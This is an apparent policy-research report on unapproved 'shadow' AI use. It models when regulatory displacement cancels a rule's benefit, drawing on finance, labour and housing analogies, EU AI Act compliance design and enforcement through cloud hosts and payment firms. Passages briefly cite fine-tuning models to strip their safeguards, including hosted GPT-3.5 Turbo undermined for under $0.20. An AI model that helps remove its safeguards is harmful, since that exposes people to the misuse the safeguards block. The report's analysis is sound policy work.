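Some Swedish doctors have used AI tools that their workplaces had not approved. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors, collected between December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers hadn't set out to study unapproved tools and noticed their use only while sorting the answers. One doctor entered a patient's history and test results into an AI tool, with identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. Another had ChatGPT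 turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Most of the doctors who used unapproved tools did so through personal accounts on their own devices.

The legal risk varied with the task. Using ChatGPT to help with a diagnosis falls most directly under the device rules. Using it to keep up with research or handle paperwork often falls under hospital policy instead.

Petersson and colleagues argue that doctors were using AI to make up for the lack of approved tools, and that prohibition may increase informal use. The doctors' comments about gaps in hospital systems give the first claim some support, but in the answers about administrative work, nobody said whether they wanted a formally approved tool. The second claim comes from organisational theory, as the study didn't compare hospitals with stricter and looser rules. The study also screened out doctors who didn't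 use AI, so it can't show how common informal use was.

It is also unclear how much the device rules contributed to it. The survey began only about a year after ChatGPT's launch, when many hospitals would have had no approved chatbot even without the rules. In a commentary on the study, *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) attribute it to doctors adopting these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them. In Britain, doctors may not know whether their own use is allowed. *General practitioners’ opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* notes that, without a comprehensive policy, it remains unclear which clinical uses are authorised.

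### Leaks, breaches and bad decisions

The most quoted figure on harm is $670,000, from a 2025 IBM study of data breaches. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives it as the extra cost per breach at organisations with high levels of shadow AI, but *Journal of Accountancy* gives it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI compared with one caused by approved AI. On the first reading, the extra cost could come from weak security in general, which companies with a lot of shadow AI may also have.

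IBM found that one in five of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach due to shadow AI. Studies of breach costs usually recruit organisations that have had a breach, so the proportion among all organisations may be much lower.

Netskope reports that staff in the average organisation sent sensitive data, most often source code, to AI apps against company policy 223 times a month. The number of incidents doubled in a year, but the number of prompts grew sixfold, so incidents per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope thinks the true number of incidents is higher, because half of organisations have no enforceable data-protection policy for these apps. The count doesn't separate approved from unapproved apps, and an incident doesn't necessarily mean that a competitor obtained the data.

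All these figures describe harm to the employer. AI deployment rules are mostly meant to protect other people, such as a job applicant whom a chatbot ranks unfairly or a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis, and none of the surveys measured harm to them. Hidden use could even help patients in some cases. Rader and Brownstein note that language models built for diagnostic reasoning have outperformed clinicians on complex real-world case reports.

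Approved tools wouldn't remove the danger of bad decisions either, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether it comes from an approved tool or an unapproved one. HR Grapevine reports that two-thirds of employees in the Melbourne survey didn't check AI output for accuracy.

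## How much displacement would cancel a rule's benefit?

A rule can push some people into informal channels and still do good if it makes enough of the remaining use safer. The displacement rate at which the benefit disappears depends on how harmful each kind of use is and how much use stops altogether.

### The break-even rate

Let *h*₀ be the average harm from each use of AI before the rule, *h*₁ the harm from each use that complies with it, and *h*ᵢ the harm from each use in informal channels. A share *q* of the original use stops and a share *d* moves to informal channels. Total harm for each original use is then

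(1 − *q* − *d*)*h*₁ + *dh*ᵢ

If informal use is more harmful than compliant use, the rule lowers total harm when

*d* < [*h*₀ − (1 − *q*)*h*₁] / (*h*ᵢ − *h*₁)

The numerator is the harm the rule would prevent if nobody moved to an informal channel, and the denominator is the extra harm caused each time someone moves to one instead of complying.

Suppose each use did €10 of harm before the rule and does €6 under it, and 5% of use stops. If each informal use does €15 of harm, the limit is 4.3 ÷ 9, or about 48%. If each informal use does €40 of harm, the limit is about 13%. The table shows how the limit changes with both kinds of harm.

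| Harm per compliant use | Limit if informal use does €12 of harm | Limit at €15 | Limit at €40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | 78% | 56% | 17% |
| €6 | 72% | 48% | 13% |
| €8 | 60% | 34% | 8% |

If informal use does €10 of harm, the same as all use did before the rule, no amount of displacement can cancel the benefit, because people who switch to it do as much harm as before while those who stay do less. Critics who say displacement makes a rule backfire therefore have to show that informal use is more harmful than the old, unregulated use, not just more harmful than compliant use.

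How much use stops matters too. If Danish employers' bans explain the whole difference in chatbot use, about two-thirds of users stopped and a third carried on in secret. Total harm would rise only if secret use was more than three times as harmful as the old use. When American states required age checks, people gave up only about a fifth of the time they had spent on complying adult sites, and the rest of that use escaped the rule. If AI use split the same way, unregulated use would have to be only 25% more harmful than the old use to cancel the benefit.

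The formula leaves out what the rule costs users. Suppose compliance costs €1 per use, each use that stops had been worth €8 to the user, and each use that moves to an unregulated channel is worth €0.50 less to the user. In the €15 example, the rule's net benefit with no displacement falls from €4.30 to €2.95 per original use. Each use that moves then costs society €8.50, which is €9 of extra harm plus €0.50 of lost quality, minus €1 saved on compliance. The displacement that would cancel the rule's benefit falls from 48% to about 35% of original use.

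A rule can also pass the test and still be too strict. If the rule displaces 30% of use, total harm is €8.40 per original use, which is lower than €10. Suppose a milder rule cuts harm only to €7 per compliant use, stops 2% of use and displaces 5%. Total harm would then be €7.26 per original use.

### Which users leave

Average harm can be misleading when a few users cause most of the harm. Suppose 90% of uses do €2 of harm each and the other 10% do €82 each, so the average is €10. Suppose also that complying with the rule halves the harm of any use, while moving to an unregulated channel raises it by half. If everyone complied, average harm would fall to €5.

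Average harm rises to €13.20 if the risky tenth of use leaves, but is €5.20 if an equal amount of ordinary use leaves instead. A regulator who knew only the averages would have put the limit at 50% and expected 10% displacement to be harmless in both cases.

In this example, harm would still fall, to €6.80, even if all the ordinary users left. But the benefit would be gone if about 61% of the risky use left, which is only 6% of all use. The formula still works if *h*₁ is the average harm among those who stayed and *h*ᵢ the average among those who left, but a regulator can't observe either before the rule starts.

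There is some reason to expect risky users to leave first. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Those models are most useful to people whom a hosted service would refuse. Companies with sensitive but legitimate work have a reason to stay, since they may need a supplier that is accountable for mistakes. But the American mortgages that moved to shadow banks were barely riskier than those that stayed with traditional banks.

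Moving to an unregulated channel may also add less harm than it seems to. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and others in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on ten examples undermined its safeguards for less than $0.20. If a provider lets customers fine-tune its models without checking the results, some of the most dangerous use can happen inside the formal channel.

Pollution rules can also shift activity to producers they don't cover. In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie simulated a cap on emissions from California's electricity that exempted power plants in other states. It achieved about a third of the reduction that a complete rule would have, at more than twice the cost per ton, so leakage to exempt plants cancelled most of the benefit but not all of it. Fowlie also shows that if the regulated firms are the dirtier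 ones, exempting the others can reduce emissions more than covering everyone, because production moves to cleaner plants. Similarly, displacement caused by an AI rule could do good if employers moved from a crude screening system to a fairer, exempt one.

### When leakage argues for a looser rule

In *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, the economists Dávila and Walther (2024) argue that when a rule covers only part of an activity, how strict it should be depends on how the uncovered part responds. If the uncovered activity is a harmful substitute, which grows as the rule tightens, the rule should be looser than it would be with full coverage. If it is a harmful complement, which shrinks as the rule tightens, the rule should be stricter.

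Suppose each formal use does €10 of harm and a regulator charges a fee for it. If the fee pushes no one into informal use, the best fee is €10. If four informal uses appear for every ten formal uses that the fee drives away, and each informal use does €15 of harm, the best fee is €4 (10 − 0.4 × 15). If each informal use does €30 of harm, the best fee is −€2, so the regulator should subsidise formal use. Unlike a fee, a safety duty also makes the remaining formal uses safer, a benefit this example leaves out.

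Open-weight and hosted models are mostly substitutes, but they can be complements. Gomes lists distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's answers, among the main threats from open-weight AI. A stricter limit on bulk access to a hosted model could therefore reduce harm in both channels.

Dávila and Walther applied their theory to American mortgages, using estimates by Buchak and colleagues. Raising banks' capital requirement by one percentage point cuts their mortgage lending by about 5.4% and raises shadow banks' lending by about 4.0%. Each group has about half the market, so shadow banks replace roughly three-quarters of the lending that banks lose.

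Even with that much leakage, a stricter rule tends to help if a shadow bank's loan does as much harm as a bank's, but tends to hurt if it does 1.5 times as much. Based on lending volumes alone, the turning point is about 1.34 times (5.36 ÷ 3.99), though the turning point also depends on how strictly the government already limits banks' borrowing. A fairly small error in estimating the harm from informal channels could therefore reverse the advice.

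*Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2014) makes the clearest case for loosening a rule. In its model, banks borrow too much because they don't bear the full cost of failing, so the regulator limits their borrowing. Banks can get round the limit by selling claims on their loans to money market funds, where the regulator can't see. But the funds pay less for these claims because they suspect that banks are selling their bad loans.

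The regulator can tighten the rule, which makes some banks very safe but sends more business into the shadow market, or relax it until the shadow business returns. Plantin finds that relaxing it may be better, particularly when suspicion between banks and funds is low and the shadow market works well. For AI, this suggests that the case for a looser rule gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones.

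Other models of finance support strict rules despite leakage. *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages* (Bengui and Bianchi, 2019) describes an economy where people borrow too much because they ignore how their debts worsen a crisis for everyone else. A tax on borrowing makes the economy safer, so people the tax can't reach borrow more. A small tax still leaves everyone better off, including those who pay it. The best tax could be higher or lower than without leakage, because the tax does less good per euro but the economy needs more protection.

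In Bengui and Bianchi's model, fitted to Argentina, a financial crisis occurs in about 5.5% of years without a tax on borrowing and about 0.5% with a well-designed tax that all borrowers pay. The crisis rate rises only slightly from 0.5% if half of borrowers escape the tax. Those who escape gain the most, because they benefit from the stability without paying the tax.

This reassurance applies to a different problem from displacement. In the main model, the share of people out of reach stays the same whatever the tax. In one variant, people can pay to escape, but they decide before the government sets the tax, so the government doesn't consider how many people a higher tax would drive out. An AI equivalent would be a rule that stops most voice-cloning services from copying people without their consent. If people then trusted phone calls more, a scammer with an unregulated tool could fool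 them more easily, even though the rule hadn't displaced anyone.

Displaced activity can also become safer as the rule gets stricter. *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt) finds that higher capital requirements enlarge the shadow banking sector but make the whole system safer. Stricter rules remove a subsidy that banks get from deposit insurance, so shadow banks feel less pressure to take risks to compete with them. The best capital requirement in the model is around 16%. *Capital Requirements with Non-Bank Finance* (Dempsey) also finds that raising requirements above current levels can be worthwhile, even though companies can borrow from the bond market instead.

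In all of these models, some leakage is not reason enough to abandon a rule. Loosening an AI rule makes the most sense where users can easily get a good substitute that is much more dangerous than compliant use. There is little reason to loosen it if most users would stop instead, or if those who leave would do so under almost any rule. For example, a criminal who wants a model without safeguards won't return to a supervised service because its assessment became 20% cheaper.

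A regulator could instead extend the rule to informal channels, but Dávila and Walther show that this usually helps less than its direct effect suggests, because some users return to the formal channel. If the regulator has loosened the rules there to stop people leaving, those rules don't fully account for the harm each returning use does.

### Weak rules that backfire

A looser rule isn't always a safer compromise. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a specialized use, such as in hospitals. In the model, each company can pay to make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds, and safer products earn more.

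In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25 units of safety and earns about 0.19. The finished product's safety level is 0.50. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.40, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply all 0.40 to stay in the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the product's safety level falls to 0.40.

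With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by doing no safety work. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, while a minimum of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety. If the law instead requires a safety level of 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn 0.25. Each company would have liked to do more safety work if it could have relied on the other.

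In this model, companies either comply or give up, and none leave for an informal channel. Safety falls because the developer leaves the work to the specialist, so the result doesn't support the claim that strict rules cause displacement. But it means that a government that tries to prevent displacement by weakening deployers' duties could make the product in the formal channel less safe as well.

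### How far housing, labour and finance resemble AI

The older sectors are a better guide to why people leave regulated channels than to how many will. Recurring costs should matter for AI much as they do for small firms. A company has to monitor a high-risk system and keep records for as long as it uses it, just as a shopkeeper has to keep paying tax. The entry cost of an assessment may also recur if each major update needs a new one. The risk of detection should also matter, although a model on a company's own server is harder for an inspector to find than a shop in Belo Horizonte.

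Formal status is also valuable in AI markets. Registered Brazilian firms prefer registered suppliers because of the tax credit. Similarly, AI customers often want someone they can hold responsible, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that downloadable models serve these customers poorly for now. Customers are also willing to pay several times the open-model price per token. The paper takes this as a sign that switching is costly, but some of the premium may reflect better models.

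Governments can use their purchasing to make formal status more valuable. A bipartisan American bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from foreign adversaries, with some exceptions. A software company that wanted federal contracts would then have a reason to avoid Chinese models in the products it sells to the government.

The comparison with informal settlements and shadow banks starts to fail because AI models are so easy to copy. An informal settlement needs land, and a shadow bank needs someone to buy its loans, so both take time to grow. A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, and running them costs much less each year. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Compliance consists largely of staff time and assessments,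 which may not get cheaper as quickly. Displacement could therefore grow for years even if the rule stays the same.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A city can later give titles to an informal settlement, and a regulator can close an unlicensed lender. But if a strict rule on hosted services leads a developer to publish a model's weights instead, repealing the rule won't bring them back. Suppose a rule prevents €100 million of harm a year for three years, and a model released because of it does €20 million of harm a year for twenty years. The rule would look successful in each of its three years, but in total it would cause €100 million more harm than it prevented. Only the developer's decision is irreversible, since a company that moved to a downloaded model can return to a hosted one.

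Borders also matter less for AI. A house has to be in the city where its owner wants to live, and most small firms sell to people nearby, but AI users can reach a foreign service as easily as a domestic one, and many have no domestic one. Gomes cites research by Lehdonvirta and others that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. In the other countries, even lawful use of a hosted model usually crosses a border, so a regulator couldn't treat foreign traffic as a sign of evasion.

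### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured any of the formula's five inputs for a public rule on AI deployment. The EU's high-risk duties haven't started, so researchers can't yet study compliant use under them. The harm from each use before the rule is also unknown, even for a common task such as ranking job applicants. Harm in informal channels is even harder to measure.

Slightly more is known about what share of use stops and what share moves elsewhere. The Danish survey gives a rough figure for employers' bans, and the age-check study gives a good one for adult websites.

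Unlike finance, AI also lacks a reliable count of how much use falls within the rules. In *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) used official quarterly accounts going back to 1980 to work out who holds the country's financial assets. The share held by institutions under safety supervision rose from about 65% in the early 1980s to about 75% in 2020. They also found that unsupervised institutions played a larger part in the credit boom before the 2008 crisis, and suggest that tracking this at the time might have provided a warning. Even these accounts don't report hedge funds or private equity firms separately, so the study leaves them out.

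Even rough estimates of harm could help a regulator. In the example where the rule cuts harm from €10 to €6 and 5% of use stops, suppose displacement matched the 17% estimated for American mortgages. The rule would then increase total harm only if informal use did more than about €31 of harm, or three times the old level. At 33%, the figure implied by the Danish bans, the threshold would be about €19, or about twice the old level. For some uses, such as summarising medical notes, a regulator may be able to judge whether informal use is likely to be two or three times as harmful as use was before the rule, even if nobody can put a price on either.

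## How can obligations be designed so that users stay within the rules?

Two rules can protect job applicants equally well and still push very different numbers of employers into informal AI use. The number depends in large part on the yearly cost of compliance, the point at which the duties begin to apply, whether an affordable legal tool is already on sale, and whether a company that has broken the rules can return to compliance.

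### Cheaper compliance for small firms

Free registration alone brought in few firms in Sri Lanka and Brazil, partly because of recurring costs. For example, a hypothetical AI supplier might gain €40,000 a year by complying rather than selling the same system informally, but spend €50,000 a year on the required monitoring and record-keeping. Even if the government paid for the initial assessment, the supplier would be better off letting the monitoring lapse. If the yearly cost fell to €25,000, staying compliant would leave it €15,000 a year better off. But a newcomer that had to pay €150,000 for an assessment would need ten years to earn that back, so attracting new firms may require cutting both the assessment cost and the yearly cost.

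The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduces some of each. It also makes "small mid-caps" eligible for help previously limited to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover.

| Change | Who benefits | What it mainly reduces |
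|---|---|---|
| A simplified documentation form, which outside assessors must accept | SMEs and small mid-caps | Entry cost |
| Quality management in proportion to company size | Providers, especially small ones | Recurring cost |
| Reuse of a data-protection assessment in the assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Deployers that must do both | Entry cost |
| A lower maximum fine | Small mid-caps | The cost of breaking the law |

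Most of this relief changes how a company demonstrates compliance without changing the requirements for the system itself. A small company must still cover every item in the documentation, and its quality management must still provide the required level of protection. One simplified option excludes SMEs with partner or linked companies, which stops a large group from using it through a small subsidiary.

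These limits protect the public but reduce the savings. ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the changes, cites official estimates that compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. It had also asked for more templates and practical tools, but says companies mostly got changes to the legal text.

The lower fines could discourage compliance. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, while small mid-caps now face whichever is lower. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum drops from €15 million to €3 million. If the chance of detection is 10% and the regulator always imposes the maximum, the expected fine drops from €1.5 million to €300,000. If compliance costs €400,000, breaking the law is now cheaper on average, though the company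 still risks an order to withdraw its product. The lower cap does protect companies from being ruined by an honest mistake.

The safest way to lighten compliance is to remove work that companies would otherwise do twice. For example, an AI system that meets the conditions of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products now also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where existing product-safety law protects people well enough to replace some of the AI Act's duties.

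### Duties that start at a threshold

Governments can spare small or low-risk operations by starting the heavier duties at a threshold, but this gives companies a reason to stay below it. For example, if the supplier of a hiring tool earns €20 for each applicant the tool ranks, and duties costing €60,000 a year begin at 1,000 applicants, the supplier would need about 3,000 applicants beyond the threshold to recover the cost. If it expects fewer, it earns more by stopping at 999 or by falsely reporting that it did.

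If the duties instead cost €5 for each applicant beyond the first 1,000, every extra applicant would still earn the supplier €15, so growing would always be profitable. But some duties, such as testing a system for bias, are hard to phase in because a company has either done them or it hasn't.

France's labour rules are the best-studied example. At 50 employees, a firm must set up a works council to represent its staff, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. In tax data, far more firms have 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used this pattern to estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Most of the cost rose with the number of workers, so it continued after a firm reached 50 employees. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3%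 if wages could fall freely.

Firms near the threshold also seem to innovate less. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that firms just below the threshold increased innovation less when demand grew in their export markets. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, although the loss affects incremental improvements and not radical inventions.

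But much of the apparent reluctance to grow may be false reporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from its payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form. The spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, and under-reporting by two jumped among firms with 51, a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't produce.

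Firms risk little by under-reporting their headcount on the tax form, because an error there brings no tax penalty, whereas errors in payroll records can bring heavy fines. But the tax figure is often the only public one, so a union looking for firms that should have a works council has to rely on it. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passes 49.

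Many French firms therefore seem to have grown past the threshold and skipped the duties, a form of informality on the intensive margin. This weakens the estimates of economic damage, which assume firms above the threshold obey the law. It also means the rules protect fewer workers than official headcounts suggest. Aghion and colleagues attribute the visible spike to strict enforcement and strong unions, while Askenazy and colleagues point to a lack of oversight.

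The AI Act bases its duties mainly on a system's purpose, although company size affects the paperwork and training compute affects the duties for general-purpose models. In the recitals, the European Union says it extended relief to small mid-caps partly to ease their growth beyond SME status. This raises the threshold from 250 employees to 750 but doesn't remove it. The relief covers little more than paperwork and fines, so companies have less reason to stay small than if it exempted them from the duties altogether.

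AI suppliers may find it easier to misdescribe a system than to limit their growth. A supplier could say that its hiring tool "summarises" applications, even if recruiters interview only the people with the best summaries. For AI inside regulated products, the Omnibus partly guards against this kind of relabelling. A feature that only assists users or adds convenience generally doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A similar test for hiring tools would be whether the output affects who gets an interview.

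Regulators will also have a way to look for bunching. A provider that considers its system for a listed use, such as recruitment, exempt from the high-risk duties must still register it in an EU database. ACT notes that the Omnibus simplified this registration. Many systems that only just qualify for the exemption would be the equivalent of France's spike at 49. The database won't include companies that deny their tool is for recruitment, so regulators would also need something like the French payroll records, such as logs of how employers use the tool.

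### A legal option before the ban

Governments can also make legal activity affordable before they crack down on the illegal kind. In the 1970s and 1980s, the World Bank and the Tanzanian government did this for housing in seven cities, under the "Sites and Services" programme. They marked out plots on empty land at the edge of each city, built mostly unpaved roads and laid water mains. Buyers then built their own homes.

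Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2020), in *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*, compared previously empty land just inside and just outside the project boundaries. By the 2010s, houses inside were larger, more regularly laid out and better connected to electricity. In Dar es Salaam, the programme raised land values by at least $75–100 per square metre of plot and cost no more than $13 per square metre. Differences between the owners explain up to a third of the gap in housing quality, but the remaining gap is large.

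The same programme brought roads and water to twelve existing squatter settlements. Decades later, housing there was no better than in nearby areas, and the new infrastructure had probably deteriorated. Michaels and colleagues treat this comparison cautiously because people had built there before the programme started. The International Growth Centre's policy guide *Informal settlements and housing markets* also says that adding infrastructure after people have settled costs three times as much as providing it beforehand.

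A legal option can be quite basic. *Policy options for informal settlements*, by Collier, Glaeser and colleagues, estimates that a 50 m² plot with water, sanitation and electricity in Kigali, Rwanda, would cost about $3,500, while public housing there costs over $30,000 per home. It reports that similar projects in Chennai and Mumbai allowed plots of 33 m² and 21 m² respectively, when the usual minimum was 150–200 m².

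But a legal option won't prevent informality if it mostly serves people who could already afford to comply. The later "20,000 Plots" project in Dar es Salaam shows how this can happen. *Dynamics of greenfield development* (Henderson, Libano-Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) found that landowners living there had an average of 13.8 years of schooling, compared with 8.7 for household heads across the city. Buyers bought the plots quickly but had built on only half of them by 2021. Many sites were far from the centre, and people preferred to build where they already had neighbours.

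Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision, are the EU's closest equivalent. Every member state must have at least one, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2027, only four months before the duties for hiring and credit systems begin. The EU's AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox that gives smaller companies priority, but ACT points out that the entry requirements are still unclear. Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox if they follow a testing plan.

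ACT also warns that there are too few independent bodies to assess high-risk systems. If companies can't get an assessment, they have no legal option at any price. The shortage mainly affects biometric systems and AI in regulated products such as medical devices, because suppliers of hiring and credit tools generally assess their own systems.

Sandboxes help suppliers before launch, but a one-person recruitment agency needs a compliant tool it can afford, much as office workers need an approved chatbot. In the earlier example, complying would leave the agency 10 a year worse off, while using an ordinary chatbot illegally would leave it 10 better off, so a subsidy would have to exceed 20 a year to make the agency comply.

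Gomes's proposal to subsidise monitored cloud services could help users like this agency, but much of the money might go to companies that would comply anyway. If each subsidy were 21 and nine out of ten agencies that claimed it would have complied without it, the government would spend 210 for each agency it brought into the formal channel.

Providers and governments have begun to offer the most powerful models only to users they have vetted, an approach called trusted access. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 this way. A security company that can use such a model has less reason to turn to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But an independent researcher with the same legitimate need may find it harder to pass the vetting. Like the plots in Dar es Salaam, trusted access could mainly serve users who already had good legal options.

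### Ways back into compliance

Some people will already be outside the rules by the time a government improves them. Brazilian cities have tried to bring these people back within the rules by creating special social interest zones (ZEIS), where costly planning rules don't apply. Most zones follow the boundaries of existing squatter settlements, so residents can start to comply without moving or rebuilding.

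Biderman and colleagues object that this can make neglect official, because once the rules define a settlement as compliant, the city no longer has to improve it. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market has a similar weakness. It lets a private employer keep using an old system to rank applicants without requiring the employer or the supplier to do anything for the applicants in return.

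One answer is to lower a standard only in exchange for something the affected people need. In 2008, a developer in São Leopoldo, Brazil, asked the city to cut the minimum plot size from 300 m² to 160 m². The city agreed but required the developer to invest in infrastructure and services in return.

The earlier price example shows why both sides could gain. On the same assumptions, the cheapest legal plot falls from about 12,200 to about 6,500. A household with 8,000 to spend can now buy legally, even if the promised services add 1,000. Biderman and colleagues described the deal in the year it happened, so their account shows that a developer would accept such terms, but not how well the residents lived afterwards.

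Users who have stopped following the rules also need a cheap and quick way to return to them. Between 2009 and 2013, Rwanda registered almost all its land for about $6 a parcel, according to the IGC. Neighbours marked out their boundaries together and settled disputes with local help. In Tanzania, official mapping and surveying can cost more than $3,000, which few informal owners could afford.

People may also stay hidden because they fear that applying will expose them. California's Assembly Bill 2533, passed in 2024, addresses this for secondary homes built without a permit. A city generally can't refuse a permit for such a home if it was built before 2020, unless the home is substandard under the state's health and safety code. Owners can have a contractor inspect the home confidentially before they apply. The cut-off date discourages people from building illegally now and seeking a permit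 later. But an earlier law had set the date at 2018, so some owners may expect legislators to move it again.

The EU lets AI companies that are already under investigation return to compliance. If a company offers to fix a breach, the AI Office can make the promise binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks the promise. A confidential check like California's could also reach companies that no regulator has noticed.

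Some companies will need their supplier's help to comply. If an employer turns a general AI system into a tool for ranking applicants, the European Union now requires the original provider to share technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers may do so, which would leave employers that ignored the warning with no easy way to comply.

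### Safeguards worth keeping

A government that judges a rule only by how many users stay in the formal channel may remove the wrong duties. In each version of the rule below, informal use does €15 of harm and 5% of use stops, as in the earlier example.

| Version of the rule | Harm per compliant use | Share displaced | Total harm per original use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | €6 | 30% | €8.40 |
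| No duplicate paperwork | €6 | 15% | €7.05 |
| No testing for bias | €8 | 5% | €7.95 |

Dropping the bias tests keeps more users in the formal channel, but dropping the duplicate paperwork prevents more harm.

Governments could decide which duties to keep by considering whether the people affected can see the risk, as in housing. A buyer can see that a plot is small and decide whether to accept it, so a city can relax the minimum size fairly safely. The IGC argues for keeping construction rules where occupiers can't see the danger, as with weak materials or poor building techniques. Job applicants are in a worse position than those occupiers, because they can't inspect the AI system that ranks them and the employer chooses it. By the same reasoning, governments should keep the duties to test these systems for errors and bias and to record enough for someone to check a decision later.

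Lawmakers can make obligations easier to meet. For example, a supplier may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether its system treats some groups unfairly, but data-protection law restricts the use of this information. The Omnibus allows more companies to use it for bias testing when no other data will do, provided they keep it secure and delete it afterwards.

Outright bans leave less room for compromise. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent applies to companies of every size, and they can't use real-world testing to avoid it. Some people will still make these images with downloaded models, but allowing a supervised service to make them instead would not help the people in the pictures.

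## How can enforcement keep AI use within the rules?

Some people will be better off breaking even a well-designed rule, and regulators can't inspect every employer that might rank job applicants with an unassessed model. They have to choose whom to inspect and find other companies and governments that can influence the rest. Some of the best evidence on how to do this comes from online gambling, where players can move from a licensed site to an unlicensed one in minutes, and the Swedish and Dutch regulators estimate how many do.

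### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

A regulator can put duties on the companies that AI users depend on, because those companies are fewer and easier to find than the users. Gomes cites a count of 101 public cloud regions (clusters of data centres) that offered the graphics chips AI needs, 49 of them in China and the United States. Anyone who rents those chips has an account with the company that owns them.

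*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Heim and others to make cloud companies keep records, verify what customers tell them and help enforce the rules. Under a related proposal, the US government would require these companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. Such oversight is easier for training than for everyday use, because training a large model takes a long job for one identifiable customer, while a host that runs finished models handles huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

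Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and found that the basic technology for 15 is already in commercial use. But most of these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

Gambling regulators have tried similar methods. The Dutch regulator, Kansspelautoriteit (2026), got the registry for .nl addresses to take down several sites that sent players to illegal casinos. It says big social media platforms now remove illegal gambling content quickly after a report, so people see less of it. In Sweden, unlicensed casinos generally have no apps in Apple's or Google's stores, according to the regulator Spelinspektionen's yearly estimate, *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026). Licensed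 operators earn 38% of their revenue through apps, so lacking them puts unlicensed rivals at a real disadvantage.

But unlicensed sites still attract many visitors. In 2025, companies that Spelinspektionen had banned still received 10% of Swedish visits to gambling sites, and other unlicensed sites received 17%, excluding sites where people gamble with video game items. The banned companies' share may be large partly because the regulator goes after popular sites first. Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden* reports that eight of the 20 most-visited unlicensed sites offered direct transactions with Swedish banks. The figure comes from ATG, a licensed betting company that would gain from a crackdown.

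An AI regulator could give each kind of company a different duty:

| Company | Possible duty | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Identify business customers and cut them off if a regulator orders it | Companies with their own servers, and hosts abroad |
| Commercial distributor of open-weight models | Remove models made for a banned use | Copies that people have already downloaded |
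| App store | Require proof of compliance from apps that rank applicants or score borrowers | Services that people use through a website |
| Payment firm | Refuse payments to a banned service | Free models, and payments through middlemen |

None of these duties would affect someone who has already downloaded a small model and runs it on a personal computer, because no company hosts the model and there is no payment to block. Duties on hosts work better for uses that need a large model, since few people own the hardware to run one.

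### Objections to monitoring computing power

Closer monitoring tells a host more about customers who have done nothing wrong. Ansari notes that monitoring each request raises greater privacy problems than monitoring training runs. A training record may show only that a company rented a thousand chips for a month, but a log of someone's questions to a chatbot can reveal an illness or a plan to leave a spouse.

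Monitoring can also produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a host has 100,000 business customers, and 100 of them run an unassessed hiring system. Its software detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 real cases and 999 compliant customers, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If each review costs €200, the host spends about €2,400 for each real case it finds, and compliant customers probably pay for most of that through higher prices.

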